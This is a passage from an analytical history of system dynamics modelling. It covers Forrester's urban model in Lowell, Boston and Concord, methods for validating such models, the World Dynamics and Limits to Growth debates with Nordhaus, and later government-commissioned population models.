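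The bigger problem is that Lowell never tried the surprising part of the advice. Ulak describes how the council rejected a plan in 1972 to clear slum housing for a highway and commercial buildings. Residents had protested strongly because the city had already displaced people from a neighbouring district for a road, and the MIT project was later suspected of being a pretext for reviving the plan. Instead, Lowell kept industrial land for industry, helped local firms and made landlords carry out repairs. Many planners would have recommended all of this without a computer, and repairing old homes is nearly the opposite of what Forrester had proposed. HUD could therefore have learned very little from even a spectacular recovery about whether cities should demolish cheap housing.

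Alfeld regards Lowell as a success and Ulak calls it "rather unsuccessful", but neither reports what happened to unemployment afterwards. A fair test would have compared Lowell with similar mill cities, such as Lawrence and Fall River, for ten years or more, using forecasts the modellers had written down in advance. The project didn't have the time or money to do this.

### Boston and Concord

In the autumn of 1973 the Kennedy Foundation gave the group $50,000 to comment on the Boston Redevelopment Authority's ten-year plan for the city. The agency had carried out Collins's renewal projects. Every two weeks several dozen officials, business leaders and academics met for lunch to discuss one of the agency's planning papers and a short reply from the modellers.

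The modellers argued that Boston was adding office towers for skilled commuters while more and more of its ageing housing passed to people with low incomes. In one paper they asked where the future residents of the older neighbourhoods would work. They saw little chance of clearing much housing in Boston's close-knit ethnic districts, so they recommended more jobs for low-income workers, better education and the repair of old homes. None of this was in the agency's plan, which the agency defended.

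Alfeld blamed his own group for this failure. He thought it might have had some influence if it had suggested a small change to the plan instead of attacking all of it. He also thought that events had proved the group right, because twenty years later Boston had both gleaming towers and severe poverty in Roxbury and South Boston. But many American cities developed the same contrast, and someone with only the census and the building permits could have predicted it for Boston.

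Concord, a historic suburb of 15,000 people, was a friendlier audience. Forrester and Alfeld both lived there. In late 1972 several prominent residents asked whether the theory could help them control the town's growth, and Alfeld began to meet them every two weeks. They started with models of only two stocks. In these models, something the residents knew from daily life, such as house prices, schools, open space or the journey to work, replaced land as the limit on growth.

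Every model led back to Forrester's principle of relative attractiveness, so the residents had to choose what would put newcomers off. They were willing to accept narrow roads, crowded shops and few town services in return for good schools, woodland, reasonable taxes and homes their grown-up children could afford. In the larger models that followed, affordable homes were incompatible with the residents' other wishes. Affordable homes led to rapid growth, and limiting the number of homes drove up their price.

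The town chose to limit growth by buying building plots along its scenic roads and restricting the expansion of its utilities. By 1990 it had only 16,500 people. A three-bedroom house that had sold for $42,500 in 1970 was worth more than $300,000, about seven times as much, while American consumer prices had slightly more than tripled. Few young families could afford to move in.

This is better evidence than Lowell provides, because the town acted on the models' results, which had indicated in advance that house prices would rise. The evidence is still modest, since any economist would expect prices to rise in an attractive town that stops building, and they rose steeply throughout the Boston area in the 1980s. The residents had also wanted to stop growth before they met Alfeld, so the models probably didn't change their goal, but they do seem to have helped people agree on a method and accept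 higher house prices. Alfeld gives much of the credit to the time participants spent mastering the small models, which let them argue about the assumptions as HUD's committee never could.

The people who paid most of the cost took no part in the discussions. Alfeld remarks that only newcomers paid the higher prices. Families who could not afford Concord had to live somewhere else, and the models did not include what happened to them.

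After he left MIT, Alfeld became planning director of Marlborough, a city of 30,000 west of Boston, and based its plan on the same theory without mentioning the theory or the computer. The council, the Chamber of Commerce and both local newspapers supported the plan, which included street repairs, tree planting and car parks. He took this support as proof that the theory works in practice. It also suggests that people will accept advice they find sensible without asking whether anyone has validated the model behind it, and that they demand validation when the advice is unwelcome.

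### Testing a model

In *Model validation in System Dynamics*, Barlas (1994) describes validation as building confidence that a model is useful for its purpose. Much of his scheme comes from a chapter that Forrester and his colleague Peter Senge published in 1980. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, their 17 tests fall into three groups, which concern a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications.

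The analyst first tests the model's structure by comparing each equation with what people know about the real system. The urban model's rule about land does fairly well, since developers do compete for the last good sites. Other parts do worse. Ulak points out that Forrester cited no source for giving slum housing a normal life of 50 years, and so a normal demolition rate of 2 percent a year. The model also leaves out the suburbs, which is a failure of structure if the question is why a city has lost its factories.

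Another kind of test puts extreme values into the model, because it is often easier to say what would happen in an extreme case than in an ordinary one. If a city has no free land and nobody demolishes anything, the equation for new buildings must give zero. The same test applies to the migration equation. Suppose a city had a housing factor of 1.7 and no unskilled jobs, but its jobs factor fell only to 0.6. The two factors would multiply to 1.02, so poor people would keep arriving at about the normal rate even though none of them could find work. To pass the test, the jobs factor has to fall much further.

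Tests of behaviour compare the model's output with history. Barlas wants the model to reproduce patterns, such as a long rise followed by stagnation, rather than the exact figure for each year. Forrester had claimed that his model represented processes common to all cities. Bartelet points out in *Slum dynamics* that it should therefore be able to reproduce the histories of places as different as New York and Calcutta if it starts from the right conditions. Bartelet was surprised that other system dynamics modellers had shown so little interest in testing the model or building on it.

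Passing such a test doesn't prove much, because a model can produce the right pattern for the wrong reasons. *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws* therefore treats ordinary comparisons with history as weak tests and checks of structure as strong ones, but it acknowledges that checks of structure are informal and hard to communicate. HUD's committee ran into this problem because the modellers thought their best evidence was the realism of the structure, and the committee had no agreed way to assess it.

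The most relevant tests for an official are sensitivity tests of the policy advice, which check whether a recommendation still holds when the numbers change. In Jarzynka's tests, more than thirty years later, the warning about building new housing still held, but the case for slum clearance did not. The urban model may therefore be good enough to support one piece of advice but not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is valid as a whole.

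Modellers often skip these tests, and Sterman (2002) complained in *All models are wrong* that many of the important ones are never done. Some of the tests also suit the urban model badly. Richardson argues in *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* that several of the classic tests work poorly, or don't go deep enough, for models that aren't closely fitted to data.

### How much a match with history is worth

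Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, thought his colleagues had been careless about historical data. They usually drew the simulated and real curves on one graph and asked readers whether the match was close enough, which looked unprofessional to economists. He recommended measuring the average squared error and splitting it into three parts:

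mean squared error = (m − a)² + (s − t)² + 2(1 − r)st

Here m and a are the averages of the model's figures and the actual figures, s and t are their standard deviations (how widely they spread), and r is the correlation between the two sets of figures. The first part is bias, which occurs when the model's figures are too high or too low on average. The second part occurs when the model's figures swing too much or too little, and the third when they move at the wrong times.

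Two imaginary models of a city's unemployment rate show why the split is useful.

| Year | Actual rate (%) | First model (%) | Second model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

Both models are wrong by one percentage point every year, so both have a mean squared error of 1. The first is always a point too high but predicts every rise and fall correctly, so all of its error is bias. The second has the right average, and all of its error comes from missing the swings. An official who wants to know the city's long-run unemployment should therefore prefer the second model, while one who has to budget for bad years should prefer the first.

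Sterman called a good match with history necessary but far from sufficient, because a modeller who is free to adjust enough numbers can match any set of data. This is a serious weakness in the Lowell work, because Alfeld's group began by changing a few of the model's numbers until it reproduced the city's historical growth. That match therefore could not serve as an independent test. The only hard evidence the group had about Lowell's past housing and employment to test the model against was the census and some newspaper stories.

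### Why nobody can prove such a model true

Even excellent data could not have fully settled whether the model was right, because a real city responds to wars, recessions and the fortunes of companies like Wang, which the model leaves out. The modeller can blame a failed forecast on one of these events, while a correct forecast may come from two errors that cancelled out or from causes different from those in the model.

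Sterman adds that statistical tests also rest on assumptions. Economists often test whether an estimated effect is reliably different from zero. The standard test assumes that the rest of the equation is correct and that the measurements contain no errors. If either assumption is false, the test can miss a real effect. Better methods can check some of these assumptions, but only by making others. He concludes that nobody can prove a model true, but that people can build confidence in using it for some purpose by testing it in many different ways.

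*A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models* (Barlas and Carpenter, 1987) traces the whole dispute to people's unspoken ideas about science. Barlas describes one view in which a model is either correct or incorrect, and the facts will show which, and another in which a model is one of several possible descriptions of a situation, some more useful than others. HUD's committee leaned towards the first view and Forrester's group towards the second.

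This explains why both sides felt misunderstood, but a modeller still has to provide data. Whether poor families move to a city for its cheap housing is a factual question, whatever one's philosophy of science. Sommer (1981), in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, examined the objections of Forrester and his colleagues to statistical tests and still recommended the tests as one step among several. That seems right, since an imperfect test can still catch a bad assumption.

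"Useful for a purpose" is a sensible standard as long as somebody asks whose purpose it is, because a model can be very useful for winning permits and still be wrong about how many poor families will find a home. In 1980 Alfeld began to model Palm Coast, a new town in Florida that a subsidiary of the conglomerate ITT was building. State guidelines required a share of affordable housing. The developer believed that enough homes would become cheap as they aged, and it wanted a model to help convince officials. By Alfeld's account, the modelling became intense before each hearing and died down once the company had its permits. The company's planners also learned a good deal from the model and used it to argue with their own sales staff.

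### Who has to show what

The argument between Hoben and the modellers remains. Must a modeller prove every assumption, or must a critic offer a better one?

Hoben was right on the narrow point of logic that a critic can show a model is wrong without supplying a replacement. A doctor can likewise know that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing what the patient has. The field's own standards also support him. Barlas says that a critic refutes a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with known causes, even if the model's output matches history.

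But the modellers had a good practical argument. HUD had to spend its housing budget on something, and an official who ignores the possibility that cheap homes attract people is in effect assuming that they attract nobody, which she usually hasn't proved either. Sterman borrows a distinction between observers, such as academics, who can wait for more evidence, and operators, who have to act before it arrives. The committee consisted largely of observers. With 12 percent of the city's workers unemployed, Lowell's council could not put off every decision until the observers were satisfied.

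Demanding evidence for all of the model's roughly 150 equations was also unreasonable, because most of them hardly affect the advice. Stonebraker got comparable results with 81 equations. It would be fairer to ask modellers to find the few assumptions that could reverse their recommendation and provide evidence for those. The evidence should be stronger when the action is hard to undo. Keeping a factory vacant for another six months requires much less evidence than demolishing a twentieth of a city's slum housing every year.

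Critics could then also challenge the advice without disputing the whole model, by showing that a plausible change to an assumption reverses it, as Jarzynka did for slum clearance. But they can do this only if they can run the model without its builders' help. HUD could have made that possible in 1972 by spending part of the $210,000 on computer time and a programmer who worked for the committee.

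## World Dynamics and The Limits to Growth

In June 1970 Forrester went to Bern to address the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and academics. Its founder, the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, thought that hunger, pollution and other world problems were too closely connected to study separately. According to American Scientist (2012), Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home. He published a revised version in *World Dynamics* in 1971.

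The Volkswagen Foundation then gave $250,000 for a larger model, which Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows and a team of 17 built in 18 months. Their popular account, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), warned that growth would end within a century, probably in a sudden fall in population and industry. Lane (2019), in *New Truths Begin as Heresies*, puts the two books' sales in the millions.

One objection to the urban model doesn't apply to a model of the whole world, because nobody can move in from a place the model leaves out. But there is only one world, so nobody can compare what happens when people follow the model's advice with what happens when they don't.

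### Forrester's five stocks

World2, the version in *World Dynamics*, has five stocks: population, natural resources, capital, the share of capital used in farming, and pollution. It treats the world as one place with one average income. Oil, copper and every other mineral form a single stock that can only shrink. As in the urban model, Forrester multiplied factors together:

births per year = population × 0.04 × food factor × goods factor × crowding factor × pollution factor

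Each factor equals 1 under roughly the conditions of 1970, which gives 40 births a year per 1,000 people. A similar equation gives 28 deaths. In his 1971 paper, Forrester ran the model from 1900 to 2100 and tested policy changes introduced in 1970.

| Change made in 1970 | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Resources run short, and population peaks around 2020 and then declines |
| Resource use cut by 75 percent | Resources last, but a pollution crisis follows |
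| Investment in capital raised by 20 percent | A pollution crisis comes before resources run out |
| Investment raised by 20 percent and normal births halved | Life improves for about 30 years, then the pollution crisis comes anyway |
| A package of five cuts | Population and pollution level off |

Saving resources leads to a pollution crisis because industry can keep growing for longer. In the model, nature clears light pollution in about seven months, but heavy pollution slows the clearing to as long as 20 years. Above a certain level, pollution therefore builds up faster and faster, cutting food production and raising the death rate. Population falls to one-sixth of its peak within 20 years.

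The stable world required cutting natural resource use by 75 percent, pollution and births by 50 percent each, capital investment by 40 percent and food production by 20 percent. These cuts apply to what Forrester called normal rates, which the model then raises or lowers according to conditions. He thought people were unlikely to accept the cuts in investment and food production without long study and years of argument.

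The advice on food depends on the food factor. In Forrester's tables, doubling food per person would raise births from 40 to 64 per 1,000 people and halve deaths to 14, so population would grow by 5 percent a year. A 20 percent fall in food per person would cut births to 32 and raise deaths to 37 if nothing else changed, and population would start to shrink. Other changes in the full run reduce these effects, but scarce food still limits population partly by killing people. A minister told only that growing less food helps to stabilise the world wouldn't know that. Roughly a third of people in developing countries already had too little to eat in 1970, and a model with one average person can't show who would go without.

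### The larger model

*Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter of a 1982 report to the US Congress, counts about 200 equations in the Meadows team's model, World3, and 40 in Forrester's first sketch. World3 treats the world as a single region. Its standard run assumes no major change in how people live. As the best ores and oil fields run out, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting what is left. Eventually it can't replace worn-out machines, and output falls. Farms can't get the fertiliser and equipment they need, so food runs short and the death rate rises.

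The team then tried to prevent the collapse. They doubled the resources, added unlimited nuclear power and recycling, imposed strict pollution control, doubled farm yields and gave everyone perfect birth control. Some of these changes let population and industry climb higher before the collapse, but no combination of them delayed it beyond 2100.

To get a stable world, the team also had to stop growth directly. Families had two children on average, and investment only replaced capital that wore out. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter of their 1970 levels. These policies worked if they began in 1975 but failed if they began in 2000.

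The team also moved capital into farming so that everybody would have enough to eat, even where this was uneconomic, whereas Forrester had recommended producing 20 percent less food. The same group built both models within about a year of each other and concluded from both that growth should stop, but it drew opposite advice on food from them. Anyone who took the shared conclusion about limits as support for all of Forrester's recommendations would have missed this conflict.

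Most outsiders couldn't check the larger model at first. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes how a public relations firm prepared the launch at the Smithsonian Institution in March 1972, while the full technical report took more than two and a half years to appear. A few groups of critics got drafts.

### Births, and the reply of 1974

The economist William Nordhaus, then at Yale, attacked *World Dynamics* in a 1973 article, calling it "measurement without data" in the title. He made the same case more plainly in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). He objected that Forrester assumed population would grow faster as people got richer, technology would not progress, and people would carry on as before while resources ran out.

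Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model, misused data and applied static methods to a system that changes over time. Their best argument, about births, was that Nordhaus had compared one of Forrester's relationships, which held food, crowding and pollution constant, to figures from real countries, where all of these differ. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, reports in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) that when Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as they had in history.

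Forrester's numbers show why both sides thought they were right. The table shows results from his equations for births and deaths, with food, crowding and pollution held at their normal levels.

| Material living standard (1970 = 1) | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Growth per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

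Forrester was right that births fall as people get richer, but deaths fall faster at first, so population growth speeds up slightly, as Nordhaus said. The reply was right that Nordhaus should not have compared this relationship directly with historical data.

His objection still applies in a different form. In the full model, crowding and pollution help to slow population growth as the world gets richer. In real countries, parents have had fewer children as more of their children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became available. Both explanations predict a falling birth rate, so matching the historical record doesn't show which is right, but they lead to very different advice about food. Some of the evidence was available at the time. Hecox quotes a critic who pointed out that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures. Since 1970,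 food per person has risen and the average number of births per woman has dropped from nearly five to about 2.3, so Forrester's case for growing less food now looks weak.

The objection is weaker against World3, in which rising industrial output eventually lowers the birth rate. Critics of World3 objected more narrowly that the model left poor countries almost no way to reduce births without first getting richer.

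### Adding technology

Forrester's model has no variable for technology. Robert Boyd added one in *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in *Science* in August 1972. In his version, improving technology reduced resource use and pollution and raised food production. The collapse disappeared and living standards kept rising. Boyd had assumed the technology just as Forrester had assumed its absence, so his result doesn't make the better future more likely. But it shows that a pessimist and an optimist could each have got the future they expected from much the same model.

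A research group at the University of Sussex tested both world models in *Models of Doom* (1973), using a draft of the technical report. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) summarises the group's finding that the equations for capital made overshoot and collapse typical, partly because they left no room for people to adapt. Christopher Freeman, the group's founder, reported that technical progress of 1 to 2 percent a year postponed the collapse indefinitely.

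It may seem odd that 1 or 2 percent a year could prevent a collapse when doubling the world's resources couldn't. The arithmetic of a single resource explains it. Suppose the world has enough for S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g each year. The resource then lasts

T = ln(1 + gS) / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nordhaus put the supply in Forrester's model at 400 years. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, the results are as follows.

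| Assumption about resource use | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| Grows with the economy | 85 years |
| Cut by 75 percent at once, then grows with the economy | 130 years |
| Use per unit of output falls 2 percent a year | 161 years |
| Use per unit of output falls 3 percent a year | 400 years |
| Use per unit of output falls 4 percent a year | For ever |

At a constant rate of use, the 75 percent cut would make the supply last four times as long, but with growth the supply runs out only 45 years later. In the bottom row, use shrinks by 1 percent a year, so all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. The outcome depends much more on whether progress continues, and how fast, than on the size of the original supply. Most of the remedies in *The Limits to Growth* were single improvements like the one in the second row.

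The Meadows team replied to the Sussex group that they had built technology into each relationship in their model, including both methods already in use and feasible methods that were not yet widespread. They left out anything not yet feasible because they didn't want to bet the future of society on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. That rule is reasonable for cautious planning but poor for predicting the next 130 years. Someone who applied it in 1840 would have left out electric light, artificial fertiliser and the car.

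Steady technological progress for ever is also a large assumption. A car can get lighter every year, but it can't weigh nothing. The world's energy use per unit of output has fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year since 1990, while output has grown by about 3 percent, so total use has kept rising. On that record, the world is closer to the third row than to the last one. The critics had shown that the collapse depended on an assumption about technology, which is a serious fault in a model whose authors called their conclusions robust. But they hadn't shown that technology would prevent a collapse.

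### Prices and data

Nordhaus complained that when resources run out in Forrester's model, prices don't rise and no firm recycles or looks for a substitute. He told Oltmans that the people in it behave like "dumb lemmings". The response to the oil price jumps of 1973 and 1979 partly supported his criticism. Drivers bought smaller cars, power stations switched fuels, and world oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983.

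Nordhaus's objection is much weaker for pollution. As he said in the interview, nobody owns the atmosphere, so no seller raises the price as it fills with smoke. He hoped that politics might limit pollution instead, and noted that the model contained no politics either. Political action is possible, but a modeller can't assume that it will come in time.

His title charged that Forrester had drawn none of the model's 43 variables or 22 nonlinear relationships from data. Bardi answers that Forrester had adjusted the model to fit history, and Forrester did run it from 1900 to 1970 to check that it followed the historical pattern. But, as in Lowell, a match reached by adjusting the numbers is not an independent test. Bardi's defence does not answer that charge, at least for relationships such as the one between food and births, which researchers could have checked separately.

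Nordhaus also wrote that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in Forrester's model would quadruple iron production. Bardi says that Nordhaus was looking at a single equation and that the model's other equations would correct the result. They might, but Bardi doesn't show this, and Nordhaus didn't run the full model to rule it out.

Nordhaus was least convincing when he accused Forrester of lacking humility for simulating the world to 2100. As Bardi points out, Nordhaus later built a model of climate and the economy that also ran far into the future.

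The reply appeared in Policy Sciences, which few economists read. Bardi suspects that the Economic Journal refused it but has no record of this. In another interview in the same book, Forrester told Oltmans that many reviewers had misunderstood *World Dynamics* or hadn't wanted to face the questions it raised. *The World Model Controversy* (2005) takes a less partisan view, concluding that the two sides disagreed about facts, theories, principles and values at once. More data could have settled the argument about births, but not the question of how much risk the present generation should take with the future.

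### Nordhaus returns in 1992

In 1992 the Meadows team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, with a slightly revised World3. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, was as rude as before but made a better argument. He found four conditions that a simple model of economic growth must meet for the economy to collapse, and World3 met all four.

- Production needs a resource that runs out, and nothing can replace it.
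- Food production needs land, the supply of land is fixed, and population keeps growing.
- Population grows whenever incomes rise, until most people are back at subsistence.
- Production causes a fixed amount of lasting pollution per unit of output, and there is a level of pollution that people can't survive.

All four also require that technology doesn't improve in the relevant way. Nordhaus then let it improve and let producers replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones. He gave land and natural resources a weight of 0.1 each in production, with population growing by 1 percent a year and the world using up 0.5 percent of its remaining resources each year. Income per person then grows if technical progress exceeds

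0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

In the formula, 0.2 is the combined weight of land and resources, which don't grow with the population. Progress in rich countries had historically been 1 to 2 percent a year, four to eight times the required rate.

The result depends heavily on how easily one input can replace another. In Nordhaus's equation, output is proportional to resource use raised to the power 0.1. If an economy cut its use of resources by 99 percent and kept the same workers, land and machines, it would still produce 63 percent as much as before (0.01 to the power 0.1 is 0.63). That is hard to believe of an economy with farms, ships and steelworks, so this version of his model probably allows too much substitution, although the Meadows team had allowed too little.

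Nordhaus conceded that the dispute was about facts, that theory couldn't settle it, and that even a perfect price system couldn't prevent decline if one of his four conditions held. He found that oil and coal prices fell by a factor of five to six and a half relative to American wages between 1880 and 1970, and that most minerals also became cheaper. These prices mostly stopped falling after 1970. From studies of energy, minerals, land and pollution, he estimated that scarcity would slow world growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year up to 2050, with energy accounting for half of this.

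To illustrate his fourth condition, Nordhaus supposed that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be catastrophic, and calculated that long-run emissions could then not exceed 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year. Emissions were about 6 billion tons in 1992, and fossil fuel emissions are now around 10 billion. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown his assumptions to be realistic, and output can grow without emissions if clean energy replaces coal and oil. Still, governments now worry most about the limit on what the atmosphere can absorb. In this respect, Forrester's run with plentiful resources and a pollution crisis was a better guide than the standard run, although neither world model simulated the climate.

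Nordhaus also found an error that could be seen without any theory. *Beyond the Limits* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person and said life there would be as comfortable as in Europe in 1990. Income per person in South Korea, the book's comparison, was over $7,000. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus reckoned it was still far too low.

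### The missing tests

The Meadows team stated their results boldly. They wrote in 1972 that "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century". Twenty years later they reported that collapse had been by far the most common outcome in thousands of model runs.

Running a model thousands of times proves little if none of the runs changes the assumption that matters. Nordhaus complained that nobody had systematically tested how the results changed with the model's numbers and structure. Doubling resources or farm yields leaves each of his four conditions in place, so he wasn't surprised that such runs still ended in collapse.

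In *Parameter sensitivity of the "Limits to Growth" world model* (1976), the Dutch researchers Vermeulen and de Jongh looked for small changes to World3's numbers that would greatly change its results. They found that altering three numbers about industrial capital by 10 percent each from 1975 onwards was enough to prevent the model's population collapse. The three include how long machines last and how much capital it takes to produce a unit of output, and nobody knew these figures for the whole world to within 10 percent.

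Other modellers started from different assumptions and projected different futures. A team in Argentina built a model in which resources were plentiful at constant cost and governments aimed to meet everyone's basic needs. The team concluded that poor regions could meet those needs without reaching any physical limit. It stated its political aims openly, which made it easier to see where the conclusion came from, but its assumption of plentiful resources was as firm as the Meadows team's assumption of scarcity.

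### Congress, and the effect on law

In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool. The fullest official evaluation was *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. The report compared World3 with four later studies, including the one from Argentina.

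OTA took a middle position, agreeing that population and capital can't grow forever on a finite planet but finding no physical or technical barrier to meeting everyone's basic needs for the foreseeable future. It attributed hunger to the unequal distribution of resources and consumption, and considered regional problems such as food shortages in South Asia far more likely than a global collapse. None of the purely technical changes in the five studies was enough to produce a satisfactory future, so the Meadows team had some support from other modellers on that point.

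OTA also found no generally accepted tests of whether a model was realistic, ten years after HUD's committee had run into the same problem. OTA's chapter on World3 concluded that the model was too simple and too highly averaged to produce detailed policy advice. For example, a global average for food supply is of little use to an agriculture minister in India.

Governments had mostly reached that conclusion already. Hecox reports that the politicians at the Smithsonian launch expressed guarded concern and endorsed only further study. In 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a senior member of the European Commission, urged the Commission to plan for an economy without growth, but it didn't adopt his plan. Lane mentions that President Reagan later rejected the idea of limits to growth. The United States passed strong environmental laws in these years, but the Clean Air Act of 1970 came before both books. These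 laws dealt with particular pollutants and did not restrict total investment or output. China's population policy is probably the main case in which world modelling of this kind affected a major law.

Officials accepted the modeling method more readily than the advice. By 1982 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were developing their own version of a later world model, which divided the world into regions, for long-range planning. Officials can use a model to explore possibilities without committing to a policy, whereas halting investment would have cost a great deal if the model was wrong.

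That is a defensible reason for ignoring the main recommendation in 1972, but not everything else. Recycling, pollution control and access to contraception were worthwhile whether or not a collapse was coming, and a government could reverse them if they turned out badly. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* takes a similar position to OTA's on the larger question, arguing that no growth can continue indefinitely but that there are no global physical limits within a period relevant to policy.

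### Fifty years of data

Lane insists that the two books made no forecasts and offered only general insight into how growth behaves. That is hard to accept because the Meadows team used the word "certainly". Later researchers have reasonably compared the model's results with what happened.

In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national research agency, compared three of the 1972 runs with world data for 1970 to 2000 on population, births, deaths, food, industry, services, resources and pollution. For each run, he measured how far the model's values and rates of change were from the real ones, and the typical error over the whole period. The standard run matched the data more closely than the runs with better technology or a deliberate halt to growth.

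Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with about twenty more years of data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). She used a 2005 version of World3 and added measures of human welfare and environmental impact. The two runs closest to the data were now one with twice the original resources and one with rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both within a couple of decades, but the first ends in collapse and the second in a much milder decline. Herrington said the data weren't yet enough to distinguish them.

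In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues repeatedly adjusted World3's parameters until its output matched recent data more closely. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the standard run.

These studies count against the common belief that events have disproved *The Limits to Growth*. The standard run of 1972 followed several broad trends quite well for decades. But some of the comparisons are loose. Nobody can measure the world's remaining resources as a single quantity, so Turner had to use high and low estimates of the energy left in the ground. He used carbon dioxide to stand for all lasting pollution.

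Some runs have matched the data less well. According to Nordhaus, the main run of *Beyond the Limits* projected that food per person would peak in 1994 and then fall by 40 percent over three decades, and that industrial output per person would peak around 2010. Both have continued to rise. A researcher who compares the data with several runs and reports the closest will usually find one that fits. Herrington's best match was a different run from the one Turner had chosen.

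Even a perfect match up to now would be weak evidence about whether a collapse is coming. The imaginary resource lasts 85 years, and in a second world with four times as much of it, it lasts 130. If output grows by 3 percent a year until the supply runs out, the two worlds have the same output for 85 years. The first 50 years would also look the same in a third world, where technology replaces the resource in year 80. A statistician with 50 years of flawless data on output couldn't tell which of the three worlds she lived in.

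World3 changes more gradually, but it has the same difficulty. In its equations, extracting resources takes 5 percent of industrial capital while at least 60 percent of the original stock remains. The share rises to 20 percent when 40 percent remains and to 50 percent when 30 percent remains. This rise causes the collapse in the standard run, but data from the period when the share is still 5 percent can't show how steep the rise will be or whether it will happen.

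Recalibration doesn't solve this, because Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's numbers but kept the structure that the Sussex group had criticised. One of the numbers they changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which was also among the three that could prevent the collapse in Vermeulen and de Jongh's tests. Nebel and colleagues also warned that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues, since a society in decline would probably reorganise itself.

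An official who wanted to know whether the standard run was coming true would learn more from data on its proposed cause of collapse than from another decade of population data. She could track the share of the world's investment that goes into extracting fuel and minerals, and whether it rises as the best deposits run out. If that share stayed near 5 percent while the world used up most of the fuel and minerals that geologists think exist, this explanation of collapse would be wrong, even if the population curve had fit the data well.

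## Models commissioned by governments: population, the Sahel and welfare

No government had asked for *World Dynamics* or *The Limits to Growth*, so officials could easily ignore them. In the same years, governments and aid agencies were paying for models of their own. *The Electronic Oracle* (1985) examines nine models of population, farming and economic growth, most of which official bodies had paid for. Donella Meadows, who had helped to write *The Limits to Growth*, wrote it with Jennifer Robinson.

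Meadows and Robinson were modellers who believed in the method and admitted a liking for models that called for big changes. Even so, they found that most of the nine models lacked the advantages modellers usually claim for computer models over mental ones, such as open assumptions and reliable logic.

### A finding that disappeared

In 1970 the US Congress set up a Commission on Population Growth and the American Future. The commission asked Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, how population growth would affect natural resources and pollution. A team under the economist Ronald Ridker had a year to answer. The team took an existing model of the American economy, adjusted it for family size and added figures for resource use and pollution.

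The model was built around a table with 185 industries down the side and the same 185 along the top, making 34,225 cells. Each cell gives the amount one industry buys from another to make a unit of its own product. If people buy more cars, the table shows how much more steel the carmakers need, how much more coal the steelmakers need, and so on. The table is useful for tracking these purchases, but nothing in the model responded when a resource ran short, so the simulated economy could keep using copper after it had used up the world's supply.

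Ridker's team ran four main cases, combining families of about two children or about three with faster or slower economic growth. In all of them, workers produced 2.5 percent more per hour each year. In the slower cases, they took more of the gain as leisure, working a 29-hour week by 2000. Over 30 years, these assumptions raise output per worker by about 95 percent in the faster cases and 55 percent in the slower ones.

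The team did in effect test a lower rate of productivity growth, although Meadows and Robinson complain that it never did. A footnote in their own book gives Ridker's point that a shorter work week and slower productivity growth have the same effect in the model. His slower case therefore also describes a country with an unchanged week and productivity growth of about 1.5 percent, which is close to what the United States experienced from 1973 to 1995. But the team tried nothing worse than that. No run included a drought, a depression or an embargo, and the Arab oil embargo began the year after the commission reported.

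The team did no sensitivity tests. A run cost $56 in 1972, and reading the results could take more than a day. At one run a day, changing each number in just one of the model's 185-number lists would have taken about six months. The team never published the equations or kept careful records, and a few years later it could not have repeated the runs behind its conclusions.

In the runs, slower economic growth reduced resource use and pollution more than slower population growth did, which few people on a population commission would have expected. Ridker attributed this to the higher income per person in a smaller population, since richer people consume more. If a population is 10 percent smaller but each person consumes 4 percent more, total consumption falls by only 6.4 percent.

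Ridker's own report stated this result and then softened it. Economic growth adds to a country's problems, he argued, but also to its capacity to solve them, while extra people bring few comparable advantages. That is a reasonable opinion, but it didn't come from the model. The commission's report to the President and Congress then dropped the comparison with economic growth. It listed population growth as a major cause of environmental damage and said the country would be better off with less population growth.

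This could happen without anyone lying, because Congress had asked the commission about population and the statements it kept were consistent with the model. But a senator who read only the final report would have thought smaller families were the best way to protect resources, when the model's results favored a different approach.

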